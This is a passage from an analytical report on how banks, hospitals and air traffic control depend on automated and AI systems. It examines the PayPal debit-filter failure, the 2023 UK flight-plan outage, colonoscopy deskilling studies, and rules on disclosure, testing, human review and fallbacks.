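|---|---|---|---|
| What the institution delegated | Refusing claims and freezing accounts | Choosing patients for extra help | Disputed: deciding cover, or helping to plan discharges and reviews |
| Who could override it | Bank staff, if a customer asked them to reconsider; for frozen accounts in California, mainly the state agency until March 2021 | Clinicians, mostly for patients whose scores brought them to notice | Physicians, by the insurer's account; nobody in practice, by the plaintiffs' |
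| How the problem came to light | A federal investigation | An audit by researchers | Press reports and a lawsuit, with no finding yet |

In all three cases, someone could formally depart from the software's output or ask for another decision. That right did little for patients whom the cost-based score left out, because clinicians had no particular reason to look at them, or for Bank of America customers who could not get through on the phone.

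A lawsuit against Cigna, another large insurer, concerns a process in which doctors allegedly did take part in every denial. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's summary of the complaint, a system called PxDx let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. At that speed, a doctor could deny about 3,600 claims an hour without reading any of them. In October 2026, the plaintiffs asked a court in California to let them represent three million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). If the allegation is true, requiring a doctor to approve each denial would not have helped. A minimum time for each review might have, but it would also have meant hiring more doctors.

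The people harmed by a mistake can rarely correct it themselves. Bank of America risked losing money if the filter wrongly paid a claim, but the immediate loss from a wrongly refused claim fell on the customer. An insurer similarly saves money when it ends a stay, unless the patient appeals or returns to hospital. These incentives predate the software, and a clerk with a quota could respond to them in the same way. But software lets the institution act on them in 188,000 cases without persuading hundreds of employees to refuse claims they have not read.

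### Cases that nobody investigates

The CFPB counted the honest customers whom Bank of America's filter refused, but its findings don't say how many false claims the filter correctly stopped. If it stopped the same number of false claims, 188,000, half of its refusals were right. If it stopped a million, 84% were right. That rate would be excellent for alerts that go to an investigator, far better than the 7% in the example of the bank with 1,000,000 payments, but still unacceptable for decisions that leave people without an income for months. A bank choosing between this filter and another would nevertheless want to know which figure was closer to the truth.

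Regulators and courts also see only some of the failures. Customers call to complain when their cards are frozen, and families can show a denial letter to a lawyer. The patients overlooked because of the cost-based score had no such sign that something was wrong, although there were probably many more of them. Enforcement cases therefore overrepresent abrupt refusals relative to unnoticed omissions.

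Audits, enforcement findings and lawsuits cover almost no systems that work. A bank that used a filter to sort claims and had people investigate the ones it flagged would have had nothing to settle with the CFPB. Among the 19 companies in the inspector general's report, one denied 0.4% of requests for admission to a nursing facility and another denied 23%. Either might use software to forecast how long patients will stay. If the first company does, its methods would be worth copying, but hardly anyone has a reason to sue it and find out whether it does.

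## Outages and withdrawal: what remains when the system is gone

Payment filters and flight-planning systems have both failed during ordinary business, and the records of those failures give some idea of what staff could still do without them. Hardly anyone would switch off such a system just to test how much depends on it. Doctors who use AI for some patients and not for others provide a milder test.

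### PayPal without its filter

PayPal has more than 30 million customers in Germany and collects many of their payments by direct debit, instructing the customer's bank to transfer the money. A security system normally checks these debits for fraud before PayPal sends them. Without that check, a criminal can use PayPal to take money from the bank account of someone who never agreed to pay.

In late August 2025, the system that checks PayPal's debits reportedly failed, completely or largely, and PayPal kept sending debits unchecked. The Süddeutsche Zeitung, which broke the story, did not identify its sources, according to a Reuters report carried by Business Recorder, *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns*. On Monday 25 August, after millions of suspicious debits arrived, several banks stopped accepting any debits from PayPal. They included Bayerische Landesbank,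 Helaba and DZ Bank, which processes payments for Germany's cooperative banks, according to heise online's *Paypal*.

The German savings banks' association confirmed unauthorised debits and said they had a "significant impact on payment transactions" throughout Europe, particularly in Germany. In a statement reported by stol.it, it said that its customers noticed the disruption for a few hours on Monday and that payments to and from PayPal had run normally since Tuesday morning. But some customers described debits that banks had rejected as late as 27 August, according to heise online's *Paypal problems still not over*.

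PayPal acknowledged a "temporary service interruption" that affected "certain transactions", and told heise online that the problem was technical, not a security issue. *PayPal Credits Affected German Users €10 as Banks Flag Suspicious Debits*, on Particle.news, reports that PayPal later blamed an error in a system update on 23 and 24 August and said that under 5% of German users were directly affected. Out of 30 million users, that would be fewer than 1.5 million people.

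### How much money was at stake

The Süddeutsche Zeitung put the blocked payments at more than €10 billion. A banking source told Reuters the total was somewhere between hundreds of millions and billions of euros.

The higher figure, €10 billion, seems too large for a business of PayPal's size. The company handled $458 billion of payments worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, according to PayPal's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), or about $5 billion a day. At the time, €10 billion was worth $11.7 billion, more than two days of PayPal's worldwide payments. Ordinary debits from German customers over one weekend should be a small fraction of that.

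Faulty debits might explain the difference. KPMG's *Zahlungsdienstleister-Störung* (2026), a paper by the German arm of the auditing and consulting firm, describes an incident that matches PayPal's without naming the company. According to KPMG, single debits of several hundred million euros got through. Thirty debits of €300 million would make up most of the €10 billion, and the total would then be a poor measure of how much criminals tried to steal or how many customers could not pay. KPMG gives no sources, so this is only a possible explanation.

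PayPal's own loss was far smaller. Its finance chief, Jamie Miller, told investors that the disruption took 1.5 percentage points off the quarter's growth in transaction margin, roughly what the company keeps from payments after their direct costs. Most of this was money set aside for losses. Based on PayPal's annual figures, the reduction was about $50 million, less than half of 1% of the reported €10 billion. Either the banks stopped nearly all the bad debits in time, or most of the debits they stopped were legitimate or too implausible for anyone to pay.

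### Why the banks blocked everything

KPMG, which comes closest to a technical account, says the filters were inactive from Friday evening to Monday morning. They included the module that checks for debits without a valid mandate, the customer's permission to collect the money. The banks' own systems check individual payments for oddities, such as an unusual amount for the customer, so they were poorly suited to detecting that one large company had suddenly begun to send faulty debits in bulk. Many of these systems also run only on working days, and staff mostly do not review alerts at weekends.

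KPMG's timeline fits poorly with the other reports. It says the full extent became visible only on Monday evening and banks could analyse it only on Tuesday morning, but by then the savings banks were already reporting normal service. Some banks may have noticed earlier than others. KPMG also sells reviews of fraud controls, which gives it a reason to emphasise gaps in them.

The PayPal case shows banks relying on a check that another company ran and that they could not see. When PayPal's filter stopped, the banks had no quick way to separate good debits from bad ones at that volume, so they refused them all. The case is not evidence about how well learned models detect fraud, because neither the filter's design nor a full technical report on the failure appears to be public. The filter may have used learned models, hand-written rules or both, and the fault may have been in ordinary software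 around them.

The disruption largely hurt people who had done nothing wrong. PayPal accounts for almost 30% of German online retail sales, and shops did not receive money for goods that customers had ordered. The retailer Otto suspended payments through PayPal. At Helaba, staff checked individual payments by hand to avoid booking them twice, which took time because there were so many, according to heise online's *Paypal payment blocks have a lasting effect*. PayPal's software treated a blocked debit as a sign that the customer's bank account was short of money. It displayed a negative balance and announced another attempt to collect, plus a bank fee. PayPal later gave affected customers a €10 credit, heise online's *Paypal disruptions* reports.

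Blocking every payment for some hours while the banks investigated was easy to defend, but it became harder to defend with each day that honest payments waited. The calculation for a single payment also works for a batch that a bank cannot sort. If a fraud costs £158 and refusing an honest payment costs £5, as in the earlier card example, blocking the batch is worthwhile only if more than about 3% of the payments are fraudulent. A short delay does less harm than a refusal. If each delayed payment costs 50p, the break-even share falls to about 0.3%. On Monday the banks did not know what share of the payments was fraudulent, and a few very large debits would have greatly raised the possible loss.

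A system fails open if it lets everything through when a check stops working, and fails closed if it lets nothing through. PayPal's filter failed open, and the banks then blocked the debits themselves. If PayPal's software had held back every debit the filter hadn't approved, its customers and shops would still have faced a delay, but PayPal could have ended it as soon as the filter worked again.

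### One flight plan and two computers

In August 2023, the UK's flight-plan system failed closed, as it was designed to do, shutting down rather than continuing after a serious error. The air traffic control company NATS runs the system, FPRSA-R, which takes the plan an airline has filed, works out which part of the route lies in UK airspace and sends the details to controllers' workstations. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which regulates British aviation, appointed an independent panel to investigate. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to a single flight from Los Angeles to Paris on Monday 28 August, a public holiday.

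The airline's plan was valid. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, converted it to a European format and added more waypoints (the named points that define a route), as it does for every plan. FPRSA-R found the point where the aircraft would enter UK airspace, then searched for the point where it would leave. It accepted an exit point only if the airline's original plan also contained it. Eurocontrol had added the first two candidates, so the software rejected them. The third was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL.

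The original plan contained the waypoint code DVL, but it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the software calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace well before entering it. More than 3,000 waypoints around the world share a code with another waypoint.

FPRSA-R could not skip a flight plan and go on to the next, so it disconnected itself to avoid giving controllers data that might be corrupt. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself for the same reason. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds. The backup's separate power supply, data feed and equipment room protected it against hardware faults, but it ran the same software.

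### Sixty plans an hour

FPRSA-R typically handles 800 flight plans an hour in a busy period. Staff could enter about 60 an hour by hand, or 7.5% of that. They had seven terminals because they normally type in only the few plans that the software rejects.

Controllers still had flight data at first, because their own system stores it for the next four hours. But stored data go out of date as flights change speed or route. NATS therefore used its limited capacity for manual entry mainly to update data on aircraft already in the air, and kept others on the ground. From 11:00 it limited traffic across the UK to 360 flights an hour. The limit fell to 60 at 12:20 and to 30 at 13:00, half the number of plans that staff could enter in an hour. The limits applied to departures from Europe and neighbouring regions, because NATS could not hold back long-haul flights from elsewhere. It began to ease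 the limits at 15:24 and lifted the last one at 18:03.

The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. Aviation News gives the breakdown as 300,000 people with cancelled flights, 95,000 with delays of over three hours and 300,000 with shorter delays. The panel estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million, of which airlines bore about £65 million. It found no reports of safety incidents caused directly by the failure. The fallback met the most important standard in air traffic control, safety, but only because it let so few aircraft fly.

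The repair was slow even though the fix was simple. The flight plan that caused the failure stayed at the front of the queue, so FPRSA-R received it and stopped again each time engineers reconnected the system. After remote attempts failed, an on-call engineer with detailed knowledge of the system took an hour and a half to reach the site from home. NATS waited more than three hours before calling in its most knowledgeable engineer and more than four before contacting the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft. The manufacturer then worked out within about 30 minutes that the plan had to be moved to a different queue.

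FPRSA-R had processed more than 15 million flight plans without encountering this combination of waypoints. Its reliability had left NATS's engineers with no experience of such a failure, much as Bainbridge warned. Practice alone might not have been enough, since the manufacturer thought it unreasonable to expect the engineers to find the cause unaided. Phoning the manufacturer sooner would have helped more.

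### Which lessons apply to learned models

FPRSA-R was conventional rule-based software, not a learned model. NATS had asked the manufacturer to allow for duplicate waypoints, but the programmers missed this requirement, and neither company's tests revealed the omission.

A learned model would probably have failed differently. Such a model usually produces a score for any input in the right format, however strange, so it might have given a wrong answer and moved on to the next case. A wrong answer about one flight does less harm than a national shutdown, but wrong answers about thousands of payments can accumulate for weeks before anyone notices.

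A backup that runs the same software as the main system can fail on the same input, and this applies to learned models too. If a bank runs two copies of one fraud model in two data centres, it can survive a power cut, but the second copy will miss any type of fraud that the first one misses. NATS uses different software in its main and backup systems for its most safety-critical functions, such as radio and radar, but not for flight plans, mainly because of the cost of developing, integrating and proving a second program. Neither NATS nor Frequentis Comsoft knew of any other air traffic authority that used different software for flight plans.

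The staffing also resembles that of a bank with reviewers only for the payments its model flags. Seven terminals were enough to handle the flight plans that FPRSA-R rejected, but nobody had planned for them to take over all of its work.

### The price of a better fallback

Seven terminals handling 60 flight plans an hour take about seven minutes per plan. At that rate, NATS would need about 75 terminals to enter 640 plans an hour, 80% of the usual load. It told the panel that this level of cover would require about 200 more staff, working around the clock through the busiest seven months of the year, and would cost £10.75 million a year.

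Assuming the extra staff could have prevented all the damage in 2023, they would pay for themselves if a failure of that size happened at least once every seven to nine years. That assumption overstates the benefit of the manual fallback, because staff who could handle 80% of the plans would still leave some flights on the ground. NATS also warned that so much typing would introduce more errors, and that airlines change their plans more often during disruption. The CAA panel agreed that full manual cover was not worth the money, but asked NATS to look for smaller improvements.

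Money might be better spent on more engineers than on more typists, because engineers could help when any of many systems failed. NATS estimated that keeping system experts on site at all times would take 102 additional staff and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. The panel thought this might be too much for the whole year but saw a case for it in summer. Changes to the software could also limit the damage. NATS has since added filters that stop the same kind of plan from reaching FPRSA-R. Frequentis Comsoft agreed in hindsight that the designers should not have let the backup receive a plan that had just stopped the main system.

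The two companies defended their caution in handling faults that nobody has anticipated. When the software processed the impossible route, it could not determine whether one plan was affected or many. If many plans had contained bad data, skipping one and continuing could have been dangerous.

### Endoscopists without the AI

NATS's staff could still enter flight plans correctly, but far too few. Doctors who lose an aid may instead see as many patients as before but care for them less well. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The AI marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor, called an endoscopist, looks for them. A common measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

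Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In the three months before AI arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI, or 22.4%. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the 95% confidence interval for the fall as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. At the earlier rate, the endoscopists would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 patients, so they may have missed growths in about 39 people.

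The endoscopists were still using the AI for other patients during the same months, although some accounts of the study imply that the centres had withdrawn it. The result therefore describes how the endoscopists worked between AI-assisted examinations. They might have readjusted if the AI had been removed permanently.

The study also had no control group of centres without AI. The later patients may have had fewer growths to find, the season may have mattered, or the endoscopists may have been busier. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients and examinations and still found that the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after AI arrived, but they could not adjust for anything the centres did not record.

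The figure that fits the deskilling explanation least well is the detection rate with AI switched on, which was only 25.3%. If AI normally adds three percentage points, the endoscopists should have found adenomas in about 31.4% of the AI-assisted examinations, 6.1 points more than they did. If whatever caused that shortfall also affected the unaided examinations, it would explain the entire six-point fall without any loss of skill. However, endoscopists who had become less watchful could have done worse both with and without AI. The comparison is also rough because patients were not randomly assigned to AI-assisted examinations.

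### The Norwegian trial

A trial in Norway came closer to a real withdrawal. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations that found at least one polyp (a growth) of 5 mm or more.

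| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced group of endoscopists while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its rate before the AI was introduced. Of the 13 endoscopists, six did worse than they had before the AI, five did better and two did about the same.

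The less experienced group probably kept none of its gain, even though its detection rate in the last phase was above its starting rate. Three of the seven endoscopists did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in that phase, and they had below-average detection rates. If every endoscopist had done the same share of the work as in the first phase, the group's final rate would have been about 30%, slightly below its starting rate. Its patients in the last phase were also older and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease, both of which make polyps more common.

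The results for the experienced endoscopists matter more for the comparison with Poland. The trial did not find deskilling, but it was too small to rule it out. The interval around the result allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

The two studies also measured different things. Norwegian endoscopists judged polyp size by eye during the examination, and the trial did not count polyps under 5 mm. If people who are used to AI mainly overlook tiny growths, only the Polish study could have detected the change. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results also differ because the effect fades once the AI is gone. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less across the screen when AI was marking polyps. A habit like that might persist from one patient to the next but disappear after a few weeks without the marks.

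A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues is closer to the Polish design because it tracked unaided colonoscopies after AI was introduced. Detection rates in those examinations held steady, according to Pedersen and colleagues, and improved faster among endoscopists who already found many adenomas. But over the study's three years, gains from ordinary experience could have hidden a modest loss of skill.

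Training with AI might build skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who had learned with AI had better quality measures in later colonoscopies. They studied only six endoscopists and used existing records, so the trainees may have differed in other ways.

Together, these studies make a lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy seem less likely than the Polish result alone suggested. A temporary loss remains plausible and would still matter in an outage, because the doctors seeing the first patients after a failure would have been working with AI the day before.

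The findings may not apply to work that people never do unaided. The Polish endoscopists did hundreds of examinations without AI even after it arrived, which kept them in practice. A fraud analyst whose bank has always shown her a fraud score has no such practice, and neither will a traffic planner who joins after his authority has retired its old tools.

### Testing a ward without its alerts

An outage of a hospital's records system takes away much more than the warning score, so a hospital group would learn more by withdrawing only the AI, as the Norwegian clinics did. It could switch off the alerts for randomly chosen patients and leave everything else running. If the alerts lower the risk of death among high-risk patients from 23.1% to 19.8%, as the adjusted RWJBarnabas result implies, the trial would need about 2,400 such patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the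 difference. RWJBarnabas had more than 23,000 in its study. Switching off alerts for whole wards would take more patients but would also show whether nurses go back to older ways of spotting trouble.

A trial that turned off a hospital's alerts would be hard to justify where there is strong evidence that they save lives. But at many hospitals the evidence is too weak to show whether patients would be worse off without them. The trial would have to run for several months, since staff might do badly in the first week and then recover.

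### Blocking, typing or carrying on

The three cases differ in how much work continued and in how easily anyone could see the damage.

| | Block everything | Process by hand | Carry on unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | German banks and PayPal's debits | NATS and flight plans | Polish endoscopists |
| Work that continued | None of PayPal's debits at the banks that blocked them | About 7.5% of the usual rate | Every examination |
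| Loss of quality | Honest payments refused along with bad ones | No safety incidents reported | About a fifth fewer patients with a growth found, if skill explains the fall |
| Who could see the harm | Shops and customers, within hours or days | Passengers, the same day | Perhaps nobody for years |

Blocking, which means holding work until the system returns, needs no spare staff or practice, so it is the easiest fallback to keep ready. It suits work that can wait, such as payments to shops, since a shop can usually survive being paid three days late. It does not suit a hospital ward, which cannot turn away all its patients until the software works again.

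Manual processing preserves the quality of the work but depends on having people, equipment and an order of priority. NATS exempted urgent departures from the limits. A bank could similarly let small debits through and hold large ones for staff. A simple cap on the size of a retail debit would have caught the debits of several hundred million euros that KPMG describes, without a learned model, but it would not have stopped a theft of €50.

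Carrying on without the system, even with weaker skills, causes the least disruption, but its effects are the hardest to judge. An examination that misses a growth looks the same as one of a healthy bowel, so the patient goes home reassured. A clinic would need about 825 examinations in each period, before and after AI arrived, to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%. The Polish endoscopists averaged about 42 unaided examinations each before and 34 after, too few to reliably show the change in their own results.

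When an institution has a poor fallback, people outside it often bear the consequences. NATS would have had to hire the 200 typists, but airlines bore most of the cost of the failure and passengers lost their holidays. The German banks protected accounts by refusing PayPal's debits, which left shops waiting for their money.

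## Rules meant to limit dependence

Institutions have little reason to pay for a fallback when an outage would mostly harm others, but regulators can make them prepare anyway. Almost no rules are written to limit dependence on AI as such. Existing rules are narrower. They require suppliers to describe their models, or require institutions to test the models, involve people in decisions, plan for outages and monitor their suppliers.

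### Disclosure about the model

The most detailed disclosure rule in the three sectors applies to American hospital software, and it is about to end. ONC, the US health department's health IT office, sets the criteria for certifying electronic health records. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments, according to The National Law Review.

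From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 "source attributes", together often called a model card. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these covered who built and funded the tool, what it was for, what data it was trained on, how well it performed and how the developer would maintain it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

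On 28 October 2026 ONC published a rule known as HTI-5, which removes both requirements from 28 December. ONC had proposed dropping 34 of its 60 certification criteria, but dropped only 14 after receiving more than 6,400 public comments. It still removed the model cards, although a large majority of the comments on them opposed this.

ONC justified its proposal by saying that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that the cost of complying discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for a federal rule against discrimination in care. It also said it had "no publicly available evidence" that the requirement had improved patient care, for example by getting rid of untested algorithms (quoted in Healthcare Dive, 2025).

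The government expects HTI-5 to save more than $1.5 billion, according to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). That figure covers the whole rule, so it does not show what the model cards cost. The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that ONC assumes developers will spend the savings on new technology. Hospitals therefore probably won't see lower prices.

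The American Hospital Association (2026) asked ONC to keep the cards. It said hospitals had described them as one of the few transparency standards that helped them choose and introduce AI tools. It also said the "black box" nature of algorithms was a main barrier to adoption. If so, removing the cards could slow adoption, which ONC wants to speed up.

ONC's point about clinicians doesn't address this objection, because a purchasing committee can use a card even if no nurse opens it. But the association didn't say how many hospitals had rejected or changed a tool because of a card. ONC proposed removing the requirement less than a year after it took effect, which left little time for such evidence to appear. A year before the proposal, ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) had urged clinicians to tell their leaders and suppliers, "show me the source attributes!"

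A card can reveal only some of a model's faults. The score used to select patients for extra help predicted spending on their care. If a card had said so, a committee might have asked whether spending was a fair measure of illness. But Michigan had to test Epic's first sepsis model on its own patients to find out how poorly it worked there.

Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts. A large hospital system can probably insist on it, but an independent hospital with a small legal team may have to accept the supplier's terms. Independent hospitals already reported checking their models less. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that WEDI, a health IT industry group, warned that developers might keep uncertified functions at first but drop them as products evolve. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in its next rule.

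### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act covers disclosure, testing and human oversight in one law, but it treats the three sectors very differently. Its strictest general duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Suppliers must document how they built and tested these systems and tell users how accurate the systems are.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems largely don't cover bank fraud detection. The Act lists software that judges people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but the same entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A European bank could therefore face heavier duties for a model that declines a loan than for one that blocks a customer's payments. Data protection and payment law still apply to the model that blocks payments.

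The EU AI Act classes hospital systems that triage emergency patients as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, it did the same for AI in medical devices that need approval from an outside body. A model that predicts missed appointments would usually not be high-risk. For aviation, the Act leaves most of the detail to aviation law, which must take the Act's requirements into account.

The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI. They now start in December 2027 for the listed uses and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Nobody can measure whether the duties work until they take effect.

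### Testing before use

In the United States, the FDA requires testing of software only if it counts as a medical device. Decision-support software does not count as one if it meets four legal conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with ordinary medical information, must support a health professional's decision, and must let that professional independently check the basis for its advice.

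The last condition is hard for an urgent alert to meet. In 2022, FDA guidance listed software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as an example of a device. By then, hundreds of hospitals had been using Epic's first sepsis model for years. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance for software that gives a single recommendation when only one option makes clinical sense, provided the software meets the other conditions.

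FDA clearance is also weak evidence that a device helps patients. The agency had authorised more than 1,450 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, and randomised trials supported fewer than 2% of them, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). Its writer, Michael Craige, runs a company and argues for keeping model cards. He points out that tools used in hospitals, including those that hospitals build themselves, often fall outside the FDA's authority.

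HTI-5 also reduces ONC's real-world testing requirements. Developers no longer have to submit testing plans, and fewer have to report results. The hospital association objected to this too, but the tests cover whether systems exchange data properly in ordinary use, so they would not have shown whether a sepsis score predicts sepsis.

Banks do more of their own testing. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk that set the pattern for American banks. Under the guidance, people who did not build a model should examine its reasoning, compare its predictions with what happened and keep monitoring it, even if the bank bought the model. Bank examiners check whether banks do this, but they publish little about individual models, so outsiders cannot tell how many bad models the process stops.

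Rules that apply only to models can miss some systems because of how they define a model. Bank of America's fraud filter, for example, may have been too simple to qualify. A rule based on what a system may do to a customer would cover such a filter more reliably than one based on the system's mathematics.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in November 2025. Its approach also classifies systems by how much authority they have, distinguishing those that assist a person, those that work alongside a person and those that act with more autonomy. Developers have to define the conditions in which a system should work, show that the training data cover them, and test the finished model on separate data. They also need a way to detect when the system is operating outside those conditions.

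The proposal goes further than a single accuracy figure, which can hide failures on the stormy days when planners most need a traffic forecast. But the proposal has no operating record yet, and it does not show how many storms a developer needs in the data before a planner can trust the forecast.

The FAA certifies equipment on aircraft but uses a different process for its own ground systems. Its staff list the hazards a change might create, rate their likelihood and severity, and choose controls. A separate safety office within the agency must approve the controls for the most serious hazards. The FAA's 2024 roadmap on AI safety also distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service, because test results for models that keep learning may soon be out of date.

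Neither the process nor the roadmap sets a minimum accuracy for planning tools. SMART only advises planners, so its immediate hazards may look small, which could explain its quick launch. A hazard assessment at launch can miss the slower risk that airlines will later use up the spare capacity.

### Human review

European data protection law gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The AI Act will require that people who oversee high-risk systems can override them and know about automation bias. In the United States, Bank of America's settlement with the CFPB limits fully automated refusals.

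These rules help only if the reviewer has time and a real chance to disagree. Medicare's WISeR pilot, in which AI companies help decide requests for treatment in six states, offers some evidence. Nonalgorithmic reports, from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit, that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas and that the total rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. Clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests they reviewed.

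The reviewers did not approve everything the software suggested, but the figures don't show whether they were right, or how many of the 620 automatic approvals a clinician would have refused. The companies receive part of what Medicare saves from denials, so they have little financial reason to pay for generous review. In the first three months, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six companies over problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials.

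A regulator could require institutions to report how often reviewers change the AI's decision and how long each review takes. A change rate of zero would be suspicious, but a high rate is not always good, since experiments found that people also reject correct advice. A rule that staff must be told about automation bias is easier to enforce than a rule that they must be given more time, but the evidence that it works is much weaker.

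### A fallback that works

Banks face the clearest rules on outages. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to have continuity plans for their computer systems, test those plans at least once a year and report major incidents to their regulators. British rules are closer to the removal test. They require a bank to identify its important services, set the longest disruption it can tolerate for each and show that it can stay within that limit in severe but plausible circumstances.

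DORA already applied to PayPal's European business, a bank in Luxembourg, when PayPal's security filter failed in August 2025. The rules may still have prevented other failures or shortened this one. However, keeping payments running can be the wrong plan when a fraud filter fails. Regulators would need to ask how much fraud a bank can tolerate during an outage, as well as how many hours it can be offline.

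American hospitals must plan for emergencies that cut off electronic patient data, but these plans cover the loss of whole record systems, not of a single warning score. The American Hospital Association has opposed a proposal to require hospitals to restore their systems within 72 hours of a cyberattack. It called this infeasible and said some of the proposed provisions could increase risk, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AHA urges HHS to align AI rules with existing healthcare regulations*. The association wants more disclosure from suppliers and fewer duties for hospitals, which would benefit its members. Its objection to the deadline may still be right, because a small hospital cannot rebuild a supplier's system on its own.

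A less demanding rule could require each ward to work without its AI score for one shift a year, while a supervisor still received the alerts and could step in. This would show whether nurses still knew how to calculate a NEWS score and whom to call, though it would not measure deaths.

### Control of shared suppliers

A bank that is well prepared to lose its own systems can still fail, along with other banks, when a supplier they share fails. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) therefore requires firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, consider whether they rely too heavily on one supplier, and plan how to leave any supplier that supports an important function. EU authorities also supervise the most critical suppliers directly and can fine those that do not cooperate. In November 2025 they named 19 such suppliers, including large cloud companies.

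Britain has given its regulators similar powers over "critical third parties", but the Treasury first has to designate the companies. When the House of Commons Treasury Committee published its report on AI in financial services in January 2026, the regime was a year old and the Treasury had designated none. The committee said that more than three quarters of British financial firms were using AI, and it criticised the authorities for waiting to see what happened. It urged the government to designate major AI and cloud suppliers, and asked regulators to run AI-specific stress tests.

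Such a test could examine what would happen if ten banks used the same fraud model and it missed a new scam. Switching off only the supplier's data centre would not show this, because the model can be online at every bank and still miss the scam.

Another gap is that a register of suppliers would not have led the German banks to examine PayPal's filter, because they dealt with PayPal as a sender of debits, not as a technology supplier.

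Hospitals have no close equivalent to these regimes. ONC certifies functions of Epic's software but does not supervise Epic as a company whose failure could disrupt care nationally. In air traffic control, the authority is usually the supplier's main or only customer in the country, so it has bargaining power before it signs the contract, but much less after it has retired the old system.

### What aviation does differently

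Aviation rules combine approval before use with reporting and practice afterwards. The table compares them with EU rules for banks and American rules for hospitals, except that the first row gives the American approach for banks too.

| | Aviation | Banks | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Certification or a safety assessment, depending on the system | The bank's own independent reviewers, checked by examiners | FDA review if the software is a device, otherwise the hospital's choice |
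| Reports after failures | Mandatory and confidential reports, with public investigations of serious cases | Major incidents reported to regulators, usually in private | Deaths and serious injuries linked to devices |
| Practice | Pilots and controllers train for emergencies | Yearly tests of continuity plans | Plans for losing patient data, with no specific rule for losing a score |

Public reporting may be the easiest aviation practice for other sectors to copy. The inquiry into the UK flight-plan failure published the causes in detail, so other authorities could check their software for the same fault. After the PayPal failure, banks had mainly press reports and short company statements to learn from.

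But aviation's methods do not guarantee good fallbacks, as the same failure showed. Incident reports also depend on somebody noticing that something went wrong. A missed fraud or an overlooked patient often doesn't leave a clear record the way two aircraft coming too close does, so banks and hospitals would need to check unflagged cases at random to get a similar record.

Certification also works better for systems whose task stays the same. ACAS X can keep the same table for years because the physics of a collision course does not change, but fraudsters keep changing their methods. If a regulator had to approve each new version of a fraud model, the bank might always be using one built to detect outdated methods.

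### The cost of waiting

Heavy rules can do harm by delaying systems that work. If a warning system gave a hospital group with 60,000 patients a year the same benefit that the CONCERN trial found, one fewer death for every 250 patients, each year of delay would mean 240 more deaths. Fixed compliance costs are also hardest on small developers, and ONC argues that fewer certification requirements will bring in more competitors and give hospitals more choice. Even the American Hospital Association's *AHA Response to HHS RFI on AI in Health Care* agrees that excessive regulation can raise costs and stifle innovation.

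The argument is strong for tools with evidence like CONCERN's, but few have it. Delaying Epic's first sepsis model by the same year would have done patients little harm and spared staff thousands of false alerts. Regulators cannot know in advance which kind of tool they are delaying, but a few hospitals can find out by running it silently for some months while the rest wait. At the CONCERN rate, a three-month wait would mean about 60 avoidable deaths in the group if the tool worked, so even a short test needs a good reason, and a tool that has already passed a randomised trial elsewhere should need less testing.

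The FDA lets developers of AI devices submit a plan for future updates. If it accepts the plan, they can make those updates without seeking approval each time. A similar rule could let a bank retrain its fraud model every week, as long as it stayed within agreed limits on missed fraud and blocked customers and reported both.

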